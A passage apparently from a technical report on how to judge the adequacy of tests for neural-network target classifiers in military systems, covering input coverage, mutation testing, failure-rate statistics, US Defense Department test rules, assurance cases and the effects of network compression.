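Lanus and Freeman, whose work the Pentagon's operational test office helped to fund, describe a classifier that recognised aircraft in overhead images of California. Its performance dropped when it was trained on southern images and used on northern ones, but not when it was trained on northern images and used on southern ones. The share of southern pairs of input conditions that also appeared in the northern images was 10% higher than the share of northern pairs that appeared in the southern images. This fits the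 theory, but with only two regions, the coverage figures had an even chance of matching the result by luck.

Other cited experiments also support measuring coverage of input conditions. A network tested on altered digit images did better when every combination of conditions in the test had occurred in training than when some were new. In another study, researchers added a few images from the target region to the training data. Accuracy improved more when they chose images that filled gaps in coverage than when they chose the same number at random.

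Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage of input conditions can mislead if the list of factors omits an important one or includes an irrelevant one. To find out which factors matter, researchers can remove one combination of factor values from the training data, train a new network, and compare its results on tests with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the network found and how many of its detections were right. Season affected only the number found, and the satellite's viewing angle from vertical affected neither.

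Continuous factors such as range cause another problem. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* explains that testers have to divide them into a finite number of values. If "long range" means anything beyond 500 metres, a photograph taken at 510 metres covers it, even if the weapon will fire from three kilometres. Someone also has to record the range, weather and viewing angle of every photograph, because the pixels alone don't supply them.

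### Letting a network find the features

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, use a variational autoencoder instead of writing the list by hand. One of its two networks compresses an image into a small set of numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from them. For the reconstruction to be accurate, the numbers have to capture the features that vary most between images, such as an object's size or position.

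The calculation of Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) has five steps:

1. A detector removes test images that look unlike the training data.
2. The autoencoder compresses each remaining image, and the tool also discards images whose numbers are too improbable.
3. The tool ignores any numbers that hardly depend on the image.
4. It divides the range of each remaining number into intervals.
5. It counts the combinations of intervals that the tests produce for any three numbers, and divides by the count of combinations that realistic images could produce.

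With five numbers and ten intervals each, there are

$$\binom{5}{3} \times 10^3 = 10{,}000$$

three-way combinations. Like the geometric diversity of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, IDC requires nothing from inside the network under test.

Dola and colleagues first checked whether IDC measures the variety of tests and not just their number. They used artificial pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts with known size, position and rotation. With shapes of only two sizes, median coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 pictures of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more pictures of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The pattern did not hold for rotation, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

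Dola and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of images that networks misclassified. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they built each series of test sets by repeatedly adding images to the previous set, so neither coverage nor the number of mistakes could fall. The number of images in each set would have correlated with mistakes about as well. Studies of neuron coverage had to compare test sets of equal size to avoid this problem, and Dola and colleagues report no such comparison for faults.

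The coverage figure also depends on the autoencoder. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the four autoencoders kept 11, 11, 25 and 63 numbers. With 20 intervals for each number, there are between 1.3 million and 318 million three-way combinations before the tool removes the unrealistic ones. The same test photographs scored highest with the autoencoder that kept 63 numbers. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals so that no standard test set would exceed 80%, which left room for their later experiments. A supplier could choose a different number of intervals to get a higher figure.

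The filter in the first step is a more serious limitation for a weapon. If the training data contains only summer photographs, the filter may discard the snow pictures that the tester most needs to count. In the experiments, it rejected the vast majority of digit and clothing images with altered brightness. *TEASMA (2023)* also notes that the method works only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. IDC could therefore approach 100% even if the test set contains no snow pictures, just as structural coverage can.

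Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later built CIT4DNN, a tool that generates varied and rare test images from the compressed numbers a generative model uses to represent images. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that CIT4DNN's tests reach 100% adequacy. This means they cover the combinations in the generative model, but the model may be missing the same conditions as the training data.

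### Seeding defects

Input coverage shows which situations the tests include, but not whether the tests would detect a defect. Mutation testing checks this directly. Testers run the same tests on the original and on mutants, which are copies with a seeded defect, as in the Java experiments. If a mutant's results differ from the original's, the tests have "killed" it.

Early tools such as *DeepMutation* (2018) seeded defects in the training data, the training program or the finished network. *DeepMutation* did not establish how closely these defects resembled human mistakes. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) therefore started from real faults that other researchers had collected from programming forums, bug reports and interviews. It excluded faults that crash the program, since any test would catch those, and derived 35 kinds of defect from the rest. The tool can seed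 24 of them. For example, it can mislabel or delete part of the training data, stop training too early or remove a layer's activation function. The tester must then train each faulty version.

Randomness in training makes it hard to tell whether the tests have killed a mutant. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained by the same program on the same data can give different answers to the same image. A different answer from the mutant may come from this randomness rather than from the seeded defect.

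DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the accuracy of the two groups on the test set. The difference has to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and it also has to be large compared with the variation between training runs. The measure for this is Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of originals} - \text{mean accuracy of mutants}}{\text{standard deviation between training runs}} \geq 0.5.$$

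Suppose the original models average 92.0% accuracy and the mutants 91.6%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, the effect size d is 0.8 and the tests kill the mutant. With the same average loss of accuracy but a standard deviation of 1 point, d is 0.4 and the mutant survives.

The mutation score compares the test set with the training data. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the training data reveals the defect once somebody deletes at least 5% of the training examples, but the test set reveals it only from 25%. The tool tries deletions of up to 99%, so the score is

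$$\frac{0.99 - 0.25}{0.99 - 0.05} = 0.79.$$

The overall score is the average across all kinds of defect.

Testing with seeded faults in this way takes a lot of computing. Humbatova and colleagues retrained networks 13,400 times to study five fairly small systems, and Dola and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of their mutation experiment because of the computing required. It also requires the training program and data, so a military customer would usually have to rely on the supplier to do it.

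Humbatova and colleagues checked whether the score detects poor tests by comparing full test sets with deliberately weakened ones. For the two classifiers, the weakened sets contained only inputs that the network labelled with complete confidence.

| System | Weak set: inputs | Weak set: score | Full set: inputs | Full set: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 4,813 | 11.9% | 10,000 | 100% |
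| Speaker recognition | 686 | 46.8% | 1,350 | 85.0% |
| Steering a car | 1,000 | 0% | 2,432 | 77.0% |
| Direction of gaze | 4,000 | 62.2% | 25,857 | 92.5% |

The score clearly distinguishes the two kinds of set, although the weak sets were also smaller. It may not have done this better than coverage, because k-multisection coverage and surprise adequacy were also lower for the weak sets.

Mutation testing is much worse than input distribution coverage (IDC) at showing that a test set lacks a whole kind of input. Dola and colleagues divided the digit images into those that tilt left and those that tilt right. The left-tilting digits alone had a mutation score of 100% and the right-tilting digits 93%, but their IDC was 36% and 33%, compared with 59% for the full set. By analogy, a test set with vehicles facing only one way could get a perfect mutation score.

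The score also doesn't measure whether the tests find defects that the original network already has. If the classifier mislabels every lorry seen from behind, most of its mutants may do the same, and comparing their outputs with the original's would then show no difference. A high score means that the tests are sensitive to the seeded changes, but it doesn't show that the original network is right.

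### Do seeded defects resemble real ones?

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) gathered 86 real faults for which both the faulty and the repaired version could run. They created mutants by seeding defects in the repaired versions, then compared the test inputs that revealed the mutants with those that revealed the real faults.

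They used two measures. Coupling strength is the probability that an input which exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault. Overlap is the number of inputs that expose both, divided by the number that expose at least one. Suppose a real fault causes mistakes on 100 images and a mutant causes mistakes on 40, of which 24 are the same. Ignoring random variation, coupling is 24/40 = 0.6, and overlap is

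$$\frac{24}{100 + 40 - 24} = 0.21.$$

These invented numbers are close to the actual results for defects seeded before training. Most kinds of defect had a median coupling above 0.5, with the highest at about 0.6, and median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. Tests that expose such mutants therefore have a fair chance of exposing the real fault, but the mutant and the real fault usually cause mistakes on largely different inputs.

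Defects seeded in a finished network were significantly less realistic by both measures. They are popular because they avoid retraining, which made them 60 to 150 times faster to produce in earlier studies. A tester who sees a mutation score should therefore ask how the mutants were made.

Both approaches did worst on faults in the training data, such as missing values, duplicates and outliers. This matters for a target classifier because its most likely defects include gaps and wrong labels in its training images. DeepCrime also changes only one thing at a time, while *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks (2024)* notes that real faults in these collections can combine several changes.

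The 86 faults are a biased sample because they include only faults that somebody could recreate. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the neural-network faults reported on two popular programming sites. All 86 faults were also in classifiers built with the same software, and faults in a military system may differ.

Scores from different sets of mutants are also hard to compare. Ordinary test images detected fewer than half of the mutants in the 2026 study by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, whereas the full digit set scored perfectly under DeepCrime. The seeded defects and scoring rules differ, so the higher score doesn't show that the digit images were better tests.

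### Counting failures

A buyer may care more about how often the weapon will make a mistake than about what kinds of defect remain. Statistical testing estimates the error rate from trials that resemble actual use.

If the component fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

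$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 such trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%.

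This gives the buyer a number about actual mistakes, which no coverage criterion does. But a failure rate just under 0.1% still allows nearly 100 mistakes among 100,000 objects. "95% confidence" means a component with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass the 3,000 trials about one time in twenty. Unlike formal verification, the calculation does not guarantee a correct result for any particular input.

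The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same video are not. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 100 clips of 30 frames each. Neighbouring frames show the same vehicle from almost the same angle, so the classifier will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If it does so for every clip, the tester has only 100 trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. Even images of 3,000 separate vehicles may share the same weather and camera if they all come from one exercise.

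An enemy can make the result obsolete without any change to the classifier. The overall failure rate is an average over conditions:

$$p = \sum_c w_c\, \theta_c,$$

where w_c is the share of uses that occur under condition c, and θ_c is the failure rate under that condition. Suppose the classifier fails on every vehicle under a certain kind of netting, works perfectly otherwise, and only one vehicle in 2,000 carries the netting. The failure rate is 0.05%, and there is a 22% chance that 3,000 random trials include no netted vehicle at all. "Below 0.1%" is then a true statement. But once the enemy discovers the weakness and covers half its vehicles, the failure rate is 50%.

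Ordinary statistics cannot prevent this, because they describe the conditions during the trials. Input coverage has the same weakness. Lanus and Freeman note that if the environment changes, training data may no longer be adequate and test coverage may no longer be complete. If the classifier is retrained to recognise the netting, the count of trials has to start again, because the 3,000 trials were of the old network.

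A buyer can reduce the dependence on the average by setting a failure-rate limit for each condition. For instance, the tester could turn each of the six tests in the earlier table into a group of independently collected images. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% in all six groups, the tester would need about 4,800 trials without a failure in each group, or nearly 29,000 in total. Those trials would cover every pair of the ten conditions thousands of times but would include no clear night with snow.

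## What do military and aviation rules require?

US military testers must show that their test data represent the conditions in which a system will operate. The binding manual on testing AI-enabled systems does not mention neuron coverage. Two official guidebooks define coverage by the conditions or cases in the data, not by parts of the network.

### One binding manual and two guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and binds the armed services and defence agencies. It governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which assesses survivability and lethality. For systems on a central oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exceptions.

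Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (the AI guidebook) came out in February, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (the autonomy guidebook) followed in September.

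The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, until testing procedures for them mature. A single drone could therefore carry a target classifier trained on labelled photographs, which the manual covers, and a steering network trained through reinforcement learning, which it does not.

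In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense calls AI that follows rules written by programmers "just software" and recommends the usual software tests for it, so code coverage still applies.

### Test data the developers have not seen

The Department of Defense manual distinguishes four collections of data:

| Collection | Purpose | Can the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | teaching the network | yes |
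| Validation | checking progress and adjusting the training settings | yes |
| Test | measuring what the finished network can do | yes |
| Independent test | evaluating operational performance | no |

The independent test data must represent operational conditions and share no examples with the other three collections. They must include both unfamiliar inputs and inputs that resemble the training data, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. They may be real, synthetic or a mixture.

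The ban on shared examples still allows neighbouring frames of the same video to be split between datasets, because they count as different examples. To get independent evidence, testers would have to keep each video, or preferably each exercise, within a single dataset.

The first step of Input Distribution Coverage could filter out some of the unfamiliar images that the manual requires, so testers would have to change that step to use the method here.

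Operational testers must also define criteria for judging whether their testing is adequate. The Department of Defense gives two examples in the manual:

- the diversity of the test data, which it describes as how similar or dissimilar they are to the training data, and
- whether the data contain the combinations of features that occur in the operational environment.

Combinatorial coverage counts combinations of features. The office that issued the manual also helped fund Lanus and Freeman's work on that method, which may explain the example.

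Structural measures could be more useful for the diversity criterion. Surprise adequacy, for instance, uses neuron outputs to measure how far a test lies from the training data. But the manual doesn't specify how to measure this distance or how much is appropriate. Testing only on near-copies of the training images would be inadequate, as would testing only on irrelevant pictures.

Neither example includes a figure that testers must reach. The list is open-ended, so a test agency could add neuron coverage, though nothing in the manual suggests doing so.

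### What "coverage" means in the guidebooks

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which people understand the system. By that definition, testing is adequate when it samples those conditions thoroughly. Repeating a test under identical conditions shows how much the results vary, but adds no coverage.

The guidebook lists factors such as visibility, sun angle, vegetation, snow, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that the possible combinations could number in the billions or trillions. It doesn't take many factors to get there. With 20 factors that can each take four values, there are

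$$4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

combinations, which would take nearly 350 years to run at a hundred tests a second. Covering only the pairs of values would take far fewer tests.

A note in the same chapter distinguishes this meaning of coverage from code coverage. The Department of Defense considers code coverage important for software components, but warns that code coverage "does not necessarily give any indication of test adequacy and completeness" for the whole autonomous system. The note doesn't mention neurons, but neuron coverage has the same limitation, because a coverage figure for the target classifier can't show whether a slow data link gives the operator an outdated picture.

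The AI guidebook's glossary entry for "coverage" only refers the reader to "data coverage". The Department of Defense defines this as having enough examples, with enough variety, of every case the network is supposed to handle. Data coverage is a property of the data used to train, validate and test the network, so an engineer can examine it before the network exists.

The same guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers of a conventional missile can measure its range at 0°C and 20°C and use physics to estimate the range at 10°C. No comparable theory predicts what a classifier will do between two test points. A classifier that recognises a lorry at 500 and 700 metres may still misidentify it at 600. Small changes in the input can also change the output, and retraining can make earlier test results obsolete.

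### Testing in stages

Since testers cannot try everything, the Department of Defense recommends in the autonomy guidebook that they alternate between simulations and realistic trials. Testers first run many cheap simulations, which can cover trillions of scenarios but rest on simplifying assumptions. They use the results to choose a much smaller number of expensive, realistic trials. If the trial results differ from the simulations, they look for the flaw in the simulation, correct it and repeat the cycle with more of the system included.

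The guidebook advises against spending expensive trials on conditions where the component will obviously succeed or obviously fail. This is an efficient way to find the limits of a classifier, but it distorts the failure rate. Suppose difficult conditions make up 10% of actual use and the classifier fails 5% of the time in them, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Trials in difficult conditions alone would show a failure rate of 5%, while the rate in use would be

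$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 0.59\%.$$

Testers can correct for this if they know how common each condition is.

The Department recommends choosing trials with scientific test and analysis techniques, a set of statistical methods that includes the design of experiments. According to the guidebook, other Department regulations require these techniques. Testers can use them to decide what to try next without relying on the network's internals.

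### Measuring answers and reasons

Test strategies under the binding manual must include performance measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. The guidebooks recommend the same three. If "target" is the positive answer,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{targets correctly labelled}}{\text{everything labelled "target"}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets correctly labelled}}{\text{all real targets}}.$$

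Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, and a classifier labels 60 vehicles as tanks, 45 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 98%, because it classifies 45 tanks and 935 other vehicles correctly. Its recall is 90%, because it finds 45 of the 50 tanks. Its precision is only 75%, because 15 of the 60 vehicles it would mark for attack are not tanks.

The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that accuracy alone can mislead. For example, a program that always predicts no terrorist attack would nearly always be right but would be useless. Testers therefore have to find out how much each kind of mistake matters to the mission. Unlike neuron coverage, measures of accuracy and of each kind of mistake require testers to know the correct answer for every test.

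The same guidebook does recommend examining how a network reaches its answers, but for a different purpose from coverage. A component can pass a small number of tests by luck, so testers should check whether it is right for good reasons. One method, a saliency map, estimates how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. Another, LIME, needs no access to the network's internals. It alters an input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to them.

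The autonomy guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, regardless of the object's shape. Photographs of stop signs would activate any neuron that responds to red, so neuron coverage would rise, and the vehicle would pass every test. A saliency map might reveal that the sign's shape had little effect on the vehicle's decision. A tester could also check whether the vehicle stops for an umbrella of the same red.

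The section on adapting software tests to machine learning in the Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes only metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce suitably related answers. It doesn't describe adapting code coverage to neurons, and the autonomy guidebook's chapter on testing AI models doesn't recommend neuron coverage either.

The manual also names combinatorial testing, fuzz testing and differential testing as examples of recent advances. Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing treats disagreement between similar systems as a sign of a fault. DeepXplore finds mistakes this way, with or without its coverage term.

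### Autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds requirements for weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Where the directive applies, the Department of Defense manual requires operational test plans to comply with it.

Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that testers will need to turn this requirement into a testable hypothesis. For example, they might test whether a tired operator can recognise a wrong target and cancel the attack in time. No structural criterion can measure this, because the operator is outside the network.

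The guidebook describes a formal review before the military fields such a weapon. Decision-makers need evidence that it will function as intended, is robust and complies with the directive. Several weaknesses of learned components bear on this review:

- Too many or too few examples of some object in the data could lead the weapon to attack something its users did not intend.
- Small changes in the input could have the same effect.
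- Poor behaviour in the worst case could lead to unintended attacks or a loss of control.
- An enemy who manipulates the inputs could also cause a loss of control.

A structural criterion might flag some unusual inputs, but it would not show whether the weapon handles them safely. Average accuracy would not show this either. The AI guidebook warns that improving a network's average performance can make its worst behaviour worse.

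Later changes can reopen the question of compliance. If the military retrains the network, testers have to consider how much of the earlier approval still holds and recalculate any neuron coverage figure.

### Aircraft

In civil aviation, DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical software. In its advice on military airworthiness, the Department of Defense does not propose a neuron-based replacement for learned components. The AI guidebook recommends checking whether

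- the data cover and represent the conditions of flight,
- the component behaves predictably,
- its worst-case behaviour is acceptable, and
- the design limits the harm an enemy could do by manipulating it.

Data coverage can reveal untested operating conditions, such as landings in fog, much as code coverage reveals untested code. But it has no equivalent of 100% MC/DC, because nobody has a finite list of everything an aircraft's camera might see.

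The autonomy guidebook also includes a case study of an uncrewed aircraft under the control of a neural network. Before its flight tests, a team applied system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a crash, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
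3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous command.

The team did this after the required airworthiness and safety processes, yet found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The issues included an unclear handover between the pilot and the network, and inadequate protection against leaving the aircraft's safe flight limits. The case study has no comparison group, so it can't show that this method is better than others, but testers could not have found the unclear handover procedure by measuring neuron coverage.

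### Who can see inside the network?

Even a test agency that wants to measure neuron coverage may be unable to. To a tester, a supplier's classifier may be a sealed part that takes in an image and returns a label. What the tester can calculate depends on what the supplier provides:

| What the tester has | What the tester can calculate |
|---|---|
| The network's answers and the right answers | Accuracy, precision, recall, failure rate |
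| A record of the conditions in each test | Combinatorial coverage |
| The output of every neuron for each test | Neuron coverage, top-k coverage |
| Each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data as well | K-multisection and boundary coverage |
| Neuron outputs for every training example | Surprise scores |
| The weights | Neuron path coverage, formal verification |

On paper, government testers have fairly strong access to the network. The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to give operational testers access to the training data and the network's technical specifications, and to make the relevant trained models and data rights available to the joint test team. Testers are supposed to work with the programme manager on contract terms that secure access to the network's architecture and trained parameters.

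The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists as a common problem that government testers cannot access or duplicate suppliers' key data. The department's AI guidebook says that the government sometimes cannot run the network separately from the rest of the system, let alone examine its internal structure. In those cases, testers have to look for typical failures from outside, such as sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case performance.

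Suppliers have commercial reasons to resist giving access to the details of their networks and any synthetic training data they generated, which they may regard as valuable intellectual property. The AI guidebook suggests that the government could ask for bids with different levels of access and compare the prices with the savings in testing. It also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the Department had no AI-specific guidance for acquiring major systems with embedded AI.

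A supplier could share less than the whole network. For boundary coverage with the exact training limits, a tester needs two numbers per neuron from the training data, plus the neuron outputs for each test. But the tester would have to trust that the supplier had recorded those numbers correctly and used all the training data.

Keeping the independent test data secret also makes its neuron coverage hard to calculate. The calculation requires both the images, which the testers must keep from the developers, and the network's internals, which the supplier may want to keep from the government. If neither side shares what it holds, nobody can calculate the figure. The supplier could still report coverage for its own test images, but that figure would not apply to the government's.

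One solution would be for the supplier to provide a version of the network that runs on a government computer and records neuron outputs. The manual also provides for a trusted agent who helps maintain the test data, and this agent could perhaps hold the network too.

The manual also requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a network to fit different hardware. Compression can raise coverage without any new tests. Suppose tests cover 90 of a network's 100 neurons, and the supplier then shrinks it for a missile's small computer by deleting the ten neurons that never switched on. Coverage rises from 90% to 100%.

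## What may a weapon test report conclude from a coverage figure?

In an invented example, an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A neural network sorts the vehicles in the munition's camera images into tanks, rocket launchers and civilian vehicles. The army requires that the network mislabel fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, in daylight, in any season and at ranges of up to two kilometres. The supplier reports 98% neuron coverage and offers this as proof of thorough testing.

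### The supplier's argument

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the doubts about it. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim concerns safety. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states that a safety case applies only to a given use in a defined environment. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, broken down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

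The supplier's reasoning looks like this when written out:

| Part | Supplier's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tests have found the classifier's important failures |
| Argument | The neurons contain what the network has learned, so tests that switch on nearly all of them have tried out nearly everything it learned |
| Evidence | 980 of 1,000 neurons exceeded the threshold in at least one test |
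| Doubts | None listed |

The evidence may be accurate, but the argument fails because it relies on a premise the supplier has not stated: that tests which switch on 98% of the classifier's neurons would probably expose an important failure if there were one.

Suppose the classifier mistakes tarpaulin-covered civilian lorries for rocket launchers when they are photographed from behind. The test photographs show lorries from the side and launchers from every angle, and together they activate all the neurons that respond to canvas, wheels and long boxes. A lorry seen from behind activates the same neurons in a different combination, so the tests can reach 98% coverage without including any lorries from that angle. If the tests included 50 and the classifier got all of them wrong, coverage would still be 98%. Covering the last 20 neurons would not help either, since the failure involves neurons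 that the tests have already covered.

The evidence also weighs against a weaker premise the supplier could use, that higher coverage makes important failures more likely to show up. Chen, Yan and colleagues found almost no such link on ordinary images, and the vehicle-length network passed every test at full coverage despite its fault.

### What a fuller case would need

The University of York has published a method for building such arguments, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, from the system's safety requirements to deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out the claims that a supplier has to support when testing the finished network. Applied to the munition, they are:

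| What the supplier has to show | What 98% coverage contributes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier meets the requirement on the test data | Nothing | A count of civilian vehicles labelled as targets |
| The test data are sufficient for the conditions of use | A weak hint about variety | A record of season, range, angle and vehicle type for each photograph |
| The test equipment represents the munition | Nothing | The same tests on the munition's own computer |
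| The testers worked independently of the developers | Nothing | A log of who had access to the test photographs |

Paterson and colleagues consider complete coverage of the operating conditions unlikely for most real systems. They recommend adding formal verification where possible, and collecting test data with "an adversarial mindset" so that the data over-represents realistic but difficult cases. For the munition, that would mean seeking out lorries with tarpaulins.

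The supplier could point out that *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) mentions neuron coverage, listing DeepXplore as an example of test evidence. It calls the technique "not strictly analogous" to ordinary coverage but useful for identifying inputs that are corner cases relative to the training data. DeepXplore's neuron coverage doesn't use the training data, so that description better fits boundary coverage and surprise adequacy. The same passage also requires the evidence to cover relevant variations in conditions and their combinations, which the supplier's figure leaves out.

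Even a legitimate coverage figure would be a small part of the case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the AMLAS process to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS has not been proven to make systems safer, and Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating it. It is useful here because it requires the supplier to write down the claims that a single percentage leaves out.

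### What the supplier has to report with the figure

Neuron coverage depends so heavily on its settings that "98%" means little on its own. The army therefore asks five questions and gets these invented answers:

| Question | Supplier's answer |
|---|---|
| Which criterion, and how did the tool calculate it? | Neuron coverage, without scaling, using the largest value in each feature map |
| Which threshold? | 0 |
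| Which layers? | The convolutional layers, with 1,000 feature maps; the 500 neurons in the fully connected layers are left out |
| Which test data? | 20,000 photographs from May to September: 12,000 originals and 8,000 altered copies that a tool kept because they raised coverage |
| Which network? | The 32-bit version from the supplier's laboratory |

With these answers, the army can restate the result. For 980 of the 1,000 feature maps, at least one position in at least one photograph gave a value above zero. This criterion is very easy to meet, and some of the photographs were included only to meet it. The coverage figure also depends on which layers are counted. If the tests switched on 300 of the 500 neurons that the supplier left out, coverage of all the layers would be 1,280 out of 1,500, or 85%.

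The last answer is the most serious, because the munition contains a different version of the network.

### The network in the laboratory and the network in the munition

Weapon computers have limited space and power, so developers compress networks before installing them. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) shrank networks that recognise targets in radar images by a factor of up to 18.3. They deleted whole channels (feature maps) and stored most of the remaining weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

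Storing numbers with fewer bits is called quantisation. In a common version, the software divides the range of a layer's outputs into 255 equal steps and rounds each output to the nearest one:

$$\text{stored output} = s \times \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\text{output}}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\text{largest output}}{255}.$$

If the largest output is 12.75, each step s is 0.05. A neuron whose highest output in any test is 0.02 counts as covered in the laboratory version, because 0.02 is more than 0. The compressed version rounds 0.02 to 0, because it is less than half a step, so the neuron no longer counts as covered. If 40 of the munition's 980 covered feature maps are like this, coverage falls from 98% to 94% with the same photographs.

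The change may also be smaller than that. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method for reusing proofs about a network to verify its compressed version. The proofs depend on which neurons are on and off, and many of the proofs carried over to quantised networks, which suggests that most neurons kept their states. Deleting parts of the network changed the states more. This evidence is indirect, and *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi and Rahman, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether quantisation preserves a network's internal reasoning.

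But a stable coverage figure would not reassure the army much, because a network's answers can change while its accuracy barely changes. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools and compared their answers with the originals'. None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed any answer. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the answers on 7,854 photographs, although accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The 8-bit version corrected 102 of the original's mistakes but made 114 new ones, which nearly cancelled out. In the remaining hundred or so cases, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

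Fewer of the munition classifier's answers might change, because it has only three labels and ResNet-50 has a thousand. The text classifier has two labels, and the 8-bit conversions that preserved its accuracy changed between 0.3% and 2.1% of its answers. But the two networks in the experiment that were small enough for phones lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy in 8-bit form, and a munition may well use a small network.

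Rane's results also show that "the 8-bit version" is too vague a description. Quantisation tools set their steps using a sample of images, and two conversions of ResNet-50 with the same tool and settings but different samples disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. The supplier should therefore identify the exact file, for instance with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

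### Worse in fog

Compression tends to do more damage in unfamiliar conditions, where a weapon is also likely to be tested least. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared eight networks with their quantised versions. One 8-bit version of LeNet-1 disagreed with the original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary digit images, and on 542 of 10,000 with artificial fog added. Disagreements were more common on altered or unfamiliar data in 82% of the comparisons.

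*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reports a similar pattern with 4-bit weights. One network lost 0.9 points of accuracy on clean photographs but 5.6 on photographs with severely altered contrast. ResNet-50 lost almost nothing in the cases the paper lists, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so the method can't have compressed much of the network.

Average accuracy can hide large differences on particular images. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compressed networks with similar overall accuracy behaved very differently on a small subset of images. The army would need to know if such a subset consisted of lorries with tarpaulins.

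The ship detector in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) missed more ships after quantisation, with recall down by about 8 points. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered most of the additional missed ships but caused more false alarms. An army may not accept that trade-off if the false alarms are civilian vehicles.

In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a quantised detector found nothing. Its last layer stored box coordinates of up to 640 and confidence scores of up to 1 in the same table, using a quantisation step of 7.71 for both, so every confidence score rounded to zero. Leaving the last layer out of the quantisation fixed the problem. The earlier layers of such a detector could still activate normally, so neuron coverage of those layers would not reveal the fault.

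### Checking the new version

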